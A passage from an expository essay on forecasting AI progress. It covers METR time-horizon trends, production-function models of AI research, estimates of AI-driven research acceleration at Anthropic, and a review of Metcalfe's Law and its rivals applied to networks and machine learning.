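| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

A commenter from METR objected that the data go back to 2019 and that some of these shapes would probably fit the earlier years badly. When Moss added the older models, all four shapes still fitted about equally well, though none matched the change of pace around 2024 well. He also tried a formula in which the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimated date hardly moved from his starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

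Part of the problem is that making a task ten times longer for humans doesn't always make it harder for a model by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. They found that difficulty rose steadily with task length over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's formula.

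Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so its method doesn't build in the trend. When they converted each system's estimated ability to METR's scale, the values were almost identical to METR's horizons. The chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. But nobody knows how difficulty rises with task length beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest of these tasks. If difficulty levels off again there, the horizon could rise sharply while ability grows at its usual pace. If difficulty rises more steeply, the horizon's growth could slow without any slowdown in ability.

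The spread of task lengths also affects the shape of the trend. According to *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), the share of tasks solved in one of METR's collections is enough by itself to predict the exponential trend. If a collection has the same number of tasks in each doubling of length, and models solve short tasks before long ones, each doubling of the horizon takes the same number of additional successes. A steady rise in the share of tasks solved would then look exponential when expressed as a horizon in hours. At the end of 2025, only 14 tasks lay in the range that determined the leading models' horizons, so one or two lucky successes could lengthen a horizon considerably.

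### The case for growth faster than exponential

A system with fully general human abilities might succeed at least 50% of the time on tasks of any length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which an exponential never reaches. METR calls this a good argument that the horizon will eventually grow faster than exponentially. But the argument is compatible with another year of exponential growth or another twenty, so it can't be used to predict when the change will happen. AI systems may also begin to speed up the research that improves them, which would shorten the doubling time.

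The AI Futures Project has built such growth into its forecasts. One parameter in its model sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Suppose that the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time before it. If *r* is less than 1, infinitely many doublings fit into

*T* + *Tr* + *Tr*<sup>2</sup> + … = *T* / (1 − *r*) months

With *T* = 3.6 months and *r* = 0.9, the total is 36 months. The next table starts from Astra's 40 hours in September 2026 and shows when the horizon would reach 125 working years, or 250,000 hours. (Moss uses 125 years as a possible threshold for AI Futures' "automated coder", a system that can take over a company's programming.)

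| Each doubling takes | 125 working years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | August 2033 | never |
| as long as the last | June 2030 | never |
| 5% less time | July 2029 | September 2032 |
| 10% less time | November 2028 | September 2029 |

These calculations are simplified and are not AI Futures' own forecasts, but they show why the parameter matters so much. METR warns that changing it in the full model can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating it.

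The record so far gives this kind of acceleration only weak support. The horizon doubled about every 6 months from GPT-4 to o1, every 3.7 months from o1 to GPT-5, every 3 months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, and every 4 months from Opus 4.6 to Astra. If each doubling were quicker than the last, the most recent interval should have had the shortest doubling time. The figures look more like one change of pace in late 2024 followed by a roughly constant rate. A gradual acceleration of a few per cent per doubling can't be ruled out, because the estimate for Opus 4.6 alone could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

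### Why the horizon might grow exponentially

Forecasters could choose between these shapes more confidently if they knew what caused the growth. One explanation builds on Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which uses a constant risk of failure to explain why models succeed less often on longer tasks. In this explanation, a long task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed, and the time a human needs to complete it is a rough measure of the number of subtasks. If *q* is the fraction of subtasks at which a model fails, the horizon doubles each time *q* halves.

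Suppose *q* shrinks as developers train models on more relevant experience *D*, following a power law in which *q* is proportional to *D*<sup>−*b*</sup>. The horizon is then proportional to *D*<sup>*b*</sup>. If *D* grows exponentially, so does the horizon, by the same algebra that turns Wright's Law into a version of Moore's Law. The trend lasts only as long as *D* keeps growing.

For example, if relevant experience and the horizon both grew tenfold a year, *b* would equal 1. If growth in experience then slowed to fourfold a year, the horizon would double every 6 months instead of every 3.6. At 1.5x a year, about the rate at which hardware gets cheaper, it would double about every 20 months. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured *b* or agreed on how to count relevant experience.

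There is some evidence for the first half of the explanation. Nguyen and Fithian examined repeated attempts by the same system at the same task. All the attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if failures were independent accidents with the probabilities that METR's type of formula gives. Systems therefore tend to fail repeatedly at particular tasks, as one would expect if some subtasks are beyond them. A model with fewer such gaps in its skills would have a longer horizon.

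The explanation also implies that practice in programming will not automatically lengthen horizons in medicine or robotics, where developers have less experience to train on. It suggests, too, that the fast growth since 2024 could be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January 2026 update, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of the compute budget. METR's November estimate, a doubling every 3.6 months, shows no slowdown yet, but the prediction extends through 2027.

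### How wide the error bands should be

Kwa and colleagues' original interval for when AI would reach a one-month horizon was only about two years wide. They explain in the revised paper that the interval covers noise in the data but not a possible change in the trend, which was the source of most of their uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond model technological progress as a steady drift plus permanent random shocks. Their method gives a more realistic range because it treats past changes of pace as evidence that the pace can change again.

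METR's series is short, but six of its models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra) give five changes over 4.5 years. The horizon grew from 30 seconds to 40 hours, or about 6.7x a year on average. Measured in natural logarithms, the average change is 1.90 a year and the yearly standard deviation of the shocks is about 0.52. The intervals between the models are unequal, so each shock has to be scaled by the length of its interval. The standard error of a forecast *τ* years ahead is then

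0.52 × √(*τ* + *τ*<sup>2</sup>/4.5)

With only five changes, a 95% range extends about 2.8 standard errors on each side, instead of the usual two.

| Date | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 270 hours | 54 to 1,300 hours |
| September 2029 | 6 working years | 3 working months to 150 working years |

The forecast for three years ahead ranges from systems that could do three months' work to systems that could do the work of several careers. The forecast for two years ahead has a range of more than tenfold in each direction, about as wide as Farmer and Lafond's method gives for the cost of transistors ten years ahead. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the actual errors in their data were larger than the simple formula predicts. The calculation also assumes that the horizon has no upper limit.

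Expert judgment has not clearly done better. In an informal poll, twelve METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the longest horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and ten of them gave an average of 29% for 32 hours. Astra's reported horizon passed both thresholds. A 29% event is not very surprising, so one result doesn't show that the staff were badly calibrated. But they erred in the same direction as METR's published trend, even though they knew the measurements better than almost anyone.

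### Records in speedrunning and machine learning

Most benchmarks have too few record scores to show what shape progress takes. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, therefore studied speedrunning, where players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, because it has long, reliable lists of records. In 1,731 records from 25 competitions, the typical improvement shrank as a power law in the number of earlier records. Erdil and Sevilla fitted this rule to the first ten records in each competition and predicted the sizes of the later improvements. The average error was 0.59%, compared with 0.77% for a forecast of no improvement.

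They then applied a similar rule to machine-learning benchmarks with results up to November 2021, measuring improvements in the logarithm of the odds of an error. For 254 benchmarks, they held back the last improvement and predicted it from the rest. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement. The rule was

size of the *n*-th improvement ∝ *n*<sup>−0.57</sup>

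The tenth improvement is therefore about a quarter as large as the first. The total still grows without limit, because the improvements would add up to a finite amount only if they shrank faster, with an exponent below −1. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that the benchmarks were far from their ceilings.

A rival rule, in which each improvement is a fixed fraction of the one before, had an average error of 10.8%. Under that rule the improvements do add up to a finite total, so progress has a ceiling. As with METR's chart, two formulas fit the benchmark records almost equally well, but only one implies that progress eventually stops.

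The size of any single improvement was also hard to predict. About 2% of the predictions were off by more than a factor of seven, and the model implies that about one in fifty improvements is ten times as large as the recent ones. Sudden jumps are therefore rare on any one benchmark but fairly common across hundreds of them.

Erdil and Sevilla also considered whether records might come from repeated attempts. If researchers tried ideas at a constant rate and each idea was a random draw from the same pool, the wait for each record would be about 2.7 times as long as the wait for the one before. Beating a result that 10% of ideas would beat takes ten attempts on average, and beating one that 5% would beat takes twenty. In the data, the wait between records stayed constant or grew slowly. For records to keep arriving at that pace, either the number of attempts has to grow exponentially or researchers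 have to keep finding better pools of ideas.

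## Research effort and AI's own contribution to the rate of progress

Researchers may keep setting machine-learning records at a steady pace only because they make more and more attempts. Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining Moore's Law also took ever more research effort. A law of progress may therefore have to account for researchers as well as computers. In machine learning the two are becoming harder to separate, because AI systems now do part of the research that improves them.

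### A formula with researchers in it

Michael Douglas and Sergiy Verstyuk made the most direct attempt at such a law in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*. They used the Cobb-Douglas production function (named after a different Douglas), with which economists relate a factory's output to its machines and workers:

*Y* = *AK*<sup>0.2</sup>*L*<sup>0.8</sup>

*Y* is the output of AI research, *K* is the stock of computing power, *L* is the number of researchers, and *A* is productivity, which covers everything else that affects output. If the number of researchers stays the same, doubling computing power raises output by 15% (2<sup>0.2</sup> = 1.15), and doubling output takes 32 times as much computing power. Doubling the number of researchers with the same computing power raises output by 74%.

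The exponents come from what research companies spend on pay. If 1% more computing power adds 0.2% to output and 1% more staff adds 0.8%, a company gets the most for its money when it spends four times as much on staff as on computers. We can therefore estimate the exponents from a company's accounts, provided that it spends sensibly and pays market rates. In official US figures for 2017, payroll took about 80% of the value that research and development companies added, which leaves an exponent of 0.2 for capital. The same method gives 0.45 for the US economy as a whole. Douglas and Verstyuk fitted only the average of *A* to the history of AI, not the exponents. Changing that average moves the whole curve up or down without changing its slope.

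The slope is therefore a real prediction, which is more than a line drawn through past data can offer. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

doublings of *Y* per year = doublings of *A* + 0.2 × doublings of *K* + 0.8 × doublings of *L*

If computing power doubles every two years, it goes through 0.5 doublings a year, which contribute 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 doublings of output a year. Output therefore doubles every ten years, about as fast as the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents have grown.

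But the ten-year figure holds only if *A* and *L* stay almost constant. If the number of researchers doubled every 20 years, that growth would add 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 doublings per year, and output would double about every seven years. In the US employment data that Douglas and Verstyuk used, the number of computer scientists grew faster than the workforce as a whole, although much more slowly after 2000. Papers and patents were mostly above the fitted curve in the early decades and mostly below it in the last one, as we would expect if the curve is a little too steep.

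### Why benchmarks grew faster than papers

A count of papers is a poor measure of what AI systems can do, so Douglas and Verstyuk also built an index of performance. They call it the Aggregate State of the Art in ML Index, or ASOTA Index, and it works much like a stock market index. It combines 8,858 pairs of a task and a dataset from Papers With Code, a public collection of benchmark results. On each day,

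growth of the index = average improvement on the old records × (number of improvements / number of tests added in the past year)

with more weight on tests that have more entries. Suppose that researchers beat ten records by an average of 5%, and that the collection has gained 500 tests in the past year. The index rises by 5% × 10/500 = 0.1% that day.

New tests replace those that models have mastered, so the index has no ceiling. But its growth rate depends heavily on how researchers report results. An improvement in accuracy from 90% to 95% counts as 5.6%, but if researchers report the same result as a fall in the error rate from 10% to 5%, it counts as 50%. Growth also depends on how many tests are added. If the collection had gained 1,000 tests instead of 500, the same ten records would have raised the index half as much.

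The ASOTA Index and other benchmark measures doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, three to four times as fast as the ten-year doubling time implies. The formula explained 73% of the variation in the index, but this is weaker support than it seems, because a straight line rising half as fast as the data would explain 75%.

Douglas and Verstyuk's main explanation is that AI's share of all computing has grown. Their data can't show this directly, because they include computing and workers outside AI. For *K* they converted all private US investment in computers to operations per second, and for *L* they used a census category of computer systems analysts and computer scientists. If AI's share of each had been constant, including the rest would not matter, because the average of *A* would absorb it. But Nvidia's revenue rose from the equivalent of 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to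 18% in 2022. If AI's share of computing also grew sixfold, *K* doubled 0.7 times a year instead of 0.5, and output should have doubled about every seven years, which is still too slow to match the observed progress.

Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every six months after deep learning took hold. If we make the bold assumption that all the computing power used for AI research grew that fast, output would double every 2.5 years. That rate fits the benchmarks but no longer fits the papers.

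The other correction changes the exponent, because AI companies don't divide their money like an average research firm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists and AI researchers, cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up only about a third of the cost of developing a model. That would leave up to two-thirds for computing. If the exponent is 0.67 and computing power doubles every two years, output doubles every three years, which also fits the benchmarks.

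Both corrections fit the past but give very different forecasts. With the same staff and ten times the computing power, output would be about 1.6 times as high if the exponent is 0.2 and 4.6 times as high if it is 0.67. Better data on spending could help decide between them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies report the share of research spending that goes to capital, as one sign of how far they have automated the work. If that share keeps rising, the exponent cannot be constant.

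Douglas and Verstyuk also point out that 0.2 is close to the exponents in scaling laws, which they put at 0.05 to 0.15, and take this as support for their formula. This support is rather weak, because a scaling law describes how one kind of model improves as its training budget grows, while their formula describes a whole field, including the invention of new kinds of model. They acknowledge that the two exponents need not be equal, and that one study of reinforcement learning found an exponent as high as 0.6.

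### How much work AI does

An AI system that does research adds to *L* without anyone being hired. How much it adds is disputed, and much of the evidence comes from asking employees. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's researchers said in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, by the median estimate, and that the average estimate for the later Mythos model was four times. By October, users of the company's best internal model put the figure at about 12 times in informal Slack polls.

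Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a fourfold gain very unlikely. Such a gain would mean that Anthropic got as much from its AI as from giving every employee four working hours in place of one, for meetings and thinking as well as for writing code. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt estimates the gain from Mythos at about 1.6x. Todd is also sceptical, partly because an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

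Records of code avoid the problem of self-assessment, but AI-written code may well be longer than it needs to be. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies a gain of more than 2x for researchers if each line is as good and as concise as before, though others at METR disagree with him.

The effect on progress also depends on the exponent for labour. The table shows how much research output rises when the computers stay the same, for labour exponents of 0.8 and 1/3.

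| Gain in researchers' productivity | Exponent 0.8 | Exponent 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x (Greenblatt) | 1.5x | 1.2x |
| 4x (staff, Mythos) | 3.0x | 1.6x |
| 12x (staff, October 2026) | 7.3x | 2.3x |

If computing is the scarcer input, even the 12-fold gain would do little more than double research output, because researchers who get their code written in minutes still have to wait for chips to test it on.

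### When progress would speed itself up

A single boost to research output speeds up progress but doesn't keep it accelerating. For that, better AI has to produce still better AI at a growing rate. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, and define it as acceleration that needs no additional researchers or compute from outside. Ideas tend to become harder to find, which works against this acceleration.

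Their condition is easiest to follow through one turn of the loop. Researchers double algorithmic efficiency, so the same compute trains a more capable model. This model then helps with the research. Meanwhile, researchers have used up the easier improvements, so the next doubling takes more work. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which suggests that each doubling of efficiency requires about twice the effort if the next is to arrive as quickly. The outcome therefore depends on whether the better model more or less than doubles the total research effort. In the simplest version of the model, with a first doubling that takes a year, the times would be:

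| Research effort after each doubling of efficiency | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 16 | 21 | 28 |
| 2 times as much | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.5 times as much | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |

With a factor of 2.5, each doubling takes 80% as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, infinitely many would fit into five years. In practice, some resource would run out first. Progress follows an exponential trend like Moore's Law only if the factor is exactly 2, or if growing staff and budgets make up the difference, as they did in the chip industry.

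To estimate the real factor, Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product:

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

The first term, *r*, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is about 1 if both triple each year. The second, *e*, is how much one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) adds to research effort. The third, *c*, is how much capability improves with efficiency. In the data, multiplying compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 ECI points, and efficiency is assumed to have the same effect. If *r* is 1 and *c* is 6.5, the product exceeds 1 when *e* is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

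Nobody has measured *e* directly. Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Even if the fourfold gain reported for Mythos is correct, research effort grew by only about 9% per point (1.09<sup>16</sup> ≈ 4). Each doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort about 1.5-fold, as in the first row of the table, and progress would slow without growth in other inputs. They conclude that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining but getting stronger.

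That conclusion depends heavily on *r*. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues also lists a 2026 estimate that efficiency grows 10x a year once post-training is included. If effort still triples, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort lowers *r* and raises the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation as very rough.

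The feedback can also be strong for a while and then weaken. Suppose that a training run has two parts, each of which uses 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that part's compute to a tenth reduces the total from 100 to 55, and cutting it to a hundredth reduces the total to 50.5. Efficiency never quite doubles, however much AI improves its part. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to help most where a program can quickly check the result. Progress might then accelerate in programming and mathematics but hardly at all in the skills that most of the economy uses.

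Revenue creates another feedback loop. A better model earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which produce a better model. This could speed up progress even if AI contributed no useful research ideas, but it works more slowly because data centres take time to build.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders have had little chance to measure any of this. Reports that AI has solved research problems tend to cover the successes, as METR (2026) warned in July, and those successes are hard to compare with what people contributed. METR then got access to Anthropic's records. According to Infobae, its staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and saw data on training, compute and unreleased models. They also interviewed employees.

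METR published its findings on 5 November. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's wider estimate is that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. That share is about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in Anthropic's pace, so without AI's contribution the company would be progressing roughly 1.2 times as fast as before.

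METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors), hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR gave the employees' 12-fold estimate very little weight, because people answered the polls quickly and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

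Readers can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, including much of the basis for the 80% figure. METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than it should. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

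METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It also may not have been looking for this result. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

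Spending is the most obvious rival explanation. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about 4x a year since 2023. But steady growth in spending would produce a steady rise in the index. Spending could explain a change of pace only if it grew faster after October 2025 than before, and an average over the whole period can't show whether it did. METR's statement about compute also concerns training, whereas much of a company's research compute goes to experiments. More chips for experiments could have raised research output without making any training run larger.

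The reported acceleration is large enough to call for caution. If compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a rise of about 17.6 ECI points a year, not far above the measured 14 to 16. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast while compute still grows 5x a year, efficiency would have to grow about 34x a year. Even at 1.3 times the old pace, the bottom of METR's range, efficiency would have to grow about 7x. Growth of 34x is possible if new training methods are especially good for checkable tasks, but it is well above most estimates for earlier years. METR warns that its index may exaggerate the improvement and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. It also says that its figure could turn out too low if Anthropic automates more of its research.

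Anthropic's estimates were lower but moved in the same direction. In an August report, it said that its models did not yet let the company make two years of progress in one. METR, which saw a private version of the report, found that the public version understated the acceleration. In its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x.

That month it also published an index of how much of its research AI performs. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but wasn't fully autonomous in any area measured. These shares don't measure how much faster the research goes. If the 26%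 took no human time and the rest went no faster, the same staff would finish everything only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Most of a twofold speedup would have to come from the work that people and AI do together, which agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR.

METR's assessment is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' work. METR found that progress had become faster with the help of AI, while Anthropic's other inputs were also growing. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether progress would keep accelerating if those other inputs stopped growing. A company can double its pace once and then hold the new pace for years. In that case, the chart would show two straight lines joined at a bend.

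### Forecasting when the rate can change

Moore's Law also had such a bend in the 1970s, and Moore could explain it because he had broken past growth down into its causes. A similar breakdown for Anthropic would have to separate the contributions of AI, experiments, data and staff, which is largely the information the company removed from METR's report.

Forecasters outside the companies may also be late to notice a change of pace. thezvi notes that one could argue from released models alone that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Anthropic's own estimate of the speedup rose from about 1.7x to 1.9x when METR added the newest internal models.

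The assumed rate of progress makes a large difference within two years. Under Naam's rule that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five ECI points, a pace of 15 points a year lengthens the horizon 64-fold in two years, and a pace 1.9 times as fast lengthens it about 2,700-fold. These figures are only illustrations, because Anthropic's index is not identical to the ECI, but the gap between them is far larger than the usual error in estimating a single horizon.

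A forecaster could treat the feedback condition, rather than a constant rate, as the law. Wright's Law similarly stays the same when production speeds up, and only the dates change. But Wright's exponent is roughly constant for a given product, whereas *e* has probably grown with each generation of models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Until someone can say how *e* itself changes, forecasters can use the condition to tell whether progress is accelerating now, but not to predict its rate five years ahead. METR looked only 12 months ahead and saw no sign of a serious shortage of compute, data or ideas. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the 11 weeks.

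## Metcalfe's Law and whether machine learning has an equivalent

Metcalfe's Law, which relates a network's value to its size, could apply to machine learning only if AI systems have something that works like a network. This might be their users, groups of AI agents, or the connections inside a model. But the law is disputed even for the communication networks it was meant to describe.

### From counting pairs to measuring value

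In a network with *n* members, each member can connect to *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

Ten telephones form 45 pairs, twenty form 190 and forty form 780. Doubling the membership of a large network almost exactly quadruples the number of pairs.

So far this is only arithmetic. It becomes a claim about value if we assume that every possible connection is worth the same amount. For a large network, the total value is then approximately

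*V* = *An*<sup>2</sup>

where *A* is a constant. Reed (1999), in *That Sneaky Exponential*, makes this assumption explicit. He also counts connections that nobody uses, because people pay for the option of making a call. His example is a phone that can only reach the emergency services, which people buy although they hope never to use it.

Robert Metcalfe invented Ethernet, a technology for connecting the computers in a building, and his company sold the cards that computers needed to join. Metcalfe (2006), in *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*, recalls using the argument on a slide around 1980 to persuade customers to try larger networks. If each connection to the network costs *C*, the total cost is *Cn*, while the value is *An*<sup>2</sup>. The two are equal when

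*n* = *C*/*A*

and a network above this "critical mass" is worth more than it costs. Metcalfe sold his first card for $5,000 in 1980, and by 1982 the price was $1,000. If *A* had been $50 (an invented figure), the critical mass would have fallen from 100 machines to 20.

The technology writer George Gilder named the law in a 1993 article, *Metcalf's Law and Legacy*. He wrote of "potential value" and applied the law to machines, such as computers, phones and cars, while later versions usually count users. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, people used the law to justify pursuing growth and neglecting profit, according to a summary of Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly's *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (2006). If value grows with the square of the number of users and cost grows only in proportion to that number, any company that gets big enough should make money.

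Metcalfe himself was cautious about his law, which he called a "vision thing". He applied it mostly to small networks near their critical mass and admitted in 2006 that nobody had tested it with numbers. He also suspected that the value per connection might fall in very large networks, where people receive far too much email.

### Rival formulas

Under Sarnoff's Law, an older rule, the value of a broadcasting network is proportional to its number of viewers, *n*. Viewers receive the same programme but don't connect to each other, so each new viewer adds the same amount of value.

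Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly proposed a formula between Sarnoff's and Metcalfe's. They rejected the assumption that all connections are equally valuable, as The Kurzweil Library's *Researchers* (2005) reports. Most people call a few friends often and nearly everyone else never. Suppose that a member's second most important contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. Each member then gets

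1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*n* − 1)

which grows like the logarithm of *n*. The whole network is therefore worth an amount proportional to *n* log *n*. With 1,000 members, the sum is about 7.5, and with 2,000 it is about 8.2, so doubling the network adds only 9% to what each member gets.

The difference matters when two networks merge. Joining two networks of about a million members each adds 100% to their combined value under Metcalfe's Law, but only 5% under *n* log *n*. Odlyzko and Tilly thought their formula helped explain why network owners argue about whether to connect, according to the abstract that Hettinga (2005) forwarded to a mailing list in *FYI*. Under Metcalfe's formula, joining networks of *M* and *N* members creates 2*MN* of new value, half of it for each side, so a large network would gain as much as a small one and its owner should be glad to connect.

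This is only weak evidence against Metcalfe's Law, because the owner of a large network may refuse to connect in the hope of winning the small network's customers, even if everyone's users would benefit from the connection. The economist Van Hove (2014) took no side on which formula was more realistic because he considered that an empirical question.

Reed went in the opposite direction and counted groups. The number of possible groups with at least two members is

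2<sup>*n*</sup> − *n* − 1

which is 1,013 for ten people and more than a billion for thirty. If each group could be valuable, a network that helps people form groups would be worth an amount proportional to 2<sup>*n*</sup>. *Size and network value* (2025) points out that this counts groups, not what members get from them. Each person belongs to 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> of the possible groups, so the total for all members should be *n*2<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which is even larger.

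| Formula | Doubling a network of 1,000 members multiplies its value by |
|---|---|
| Sarnoff: *n* | 2 |
| Odlyzko and Tilly: *n* log *n* | 2.2 |
| Metcalfe: *n*<sup>2</sup> | 4 |
| Reed: 2<sup>*n*</sup> | about 10<sup>301</sup> |

Reed accepts that his result can't describe what people would pay for a network, because users' total money and attention grow only in proportion to *n*, and all the possible connections and groups compete for them. The same limit applies to Metcalfe's formula.

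### What the Facebook data show

For three decades the argument was almost entirely theoretical. Van Hove (2016) notes that Briscoe and his co-authors had no data from real networks to support *n* log *n*. Then Metcalfe (2013), in *Metcalfe's Law after 40 Years of Ethernet*, fitted his formula to ten years of Facebook data, using revenue as a substitute for the network's value and the number of monthly users as its size. Zhang, Liu and Xu (2015) extended the test to Tencent, the Chinese company that runs the messaging services QQ and WeChat. Of the four formulas in the table, Metcalfe's fitted both companies best.

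In *Metcalfe's Law*, the writer Gwern concludes that networks grow in value much as Metcalfe guessed, and calls Odlyzko and Tilly's arguments quite poor. He adds that a network may have to become enormous before the effect matters, and sees hints that very large networks become less efficient. His case depends mainly on the Facebook and Tencent results, which have not held up well.

Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law*, repeated the work with data up to 2020. Metcalfe's formula fitted Facebook best only in periods ending by 2013. For periods ending later, *n*<sup>3</sup> fitted better. The last column shows a stricter test using their coefficients. It takes each formula as fitted to the years up to 2013 and predicts Facebook's 2020 revenue from its 2.8 billion users.

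| Formula | Error of fit, 2004–2013 | Forecast for 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 9.6% | $14 billion |
| *n* log *n* | 9.0% | $22 billion |
| *n*<sup>2</sup> | 2.7% | $39 billion |
| *n*<sup>3</sup> | 6.5% | $98 billion |
| *n*<sup>4</sup> | 10.3% | $232 billion |
| Actual revenue | | $86 billion |

The formula that fitted best in 2013 gave less than half the actual figure, even with the correct number of users. For Tencent, the same calculation predicts $26 billion for 2019, but the company took in $54 billion.

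Fits of this kind are easy to get because users and revenue both rise over time. If the number of users *n* grows at the rate *g* and revenue at the rate *h*, revenue is proportional to *n*<sup>*h*/*g*</sup>, whatever caused either of them to grow. An exponent of 2 may mean only that revenue grew twice as fast. Between 2013 and 2020, Facebook's users grew 2.3-fold and its revenue 11-fold, which gives an exponent of 2.9. More connections between users could have caused this, but so could improvements in advertising, the source of nearly all of Facebook's revenue.

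Tencent is a rare case in which revenue rose while the number of users fell. From 2018 to 2019, its users fell from 1.91 billion to 1.89 billion and its revenue rose by 19%. Every formula in the table would have predicted a fall in revenue. Part of the revenue came from payments and business services unrelated to its social networks, and Zhang and Xu suggest that this variety may explain the growth. Each user may also have become more valuable, or Tencent may have turned more of that value into revenue. Van Hove had argued in *Metcalfe's Law and Network Quality* (2016) that increasing variety, as well as size, may drive the value of a social network.

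The best formula also varies by company and over time. For LinkedIn, Zhang and Xu found that *n* log *n* fitted best in the early periods and *n*<sup>2</sup> in later ones. *Networks Revenues and Enterprise Value* found that Metcalfe's Law fitted Facebook, while Sarnoff's fitted Netflix, whose subscribers don't need each other to watch films.

Metcalfe's assumption about costs was even less accurate. He expected costs to grow in proportion to the number of users, but at both companies they grew roughly with the cube of that number. Facebook spent $6.86 per user in 2014 and $20.30 in 2020. Investors who trusted that size alone would bring profits were relying on the cost assumption as much as on the square law.

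### Users who supply data

Machine learning could have a kind of network effect that telephones lack. People who use a product produce data, the developer uses the data to train a better model, and the better model attracts more people. In a 2021 article in the *Academy of Management Review*, Gregory and colleagues call this a data network effect, in which a platform becomes more valuable to each user as it learns more from its users' data.

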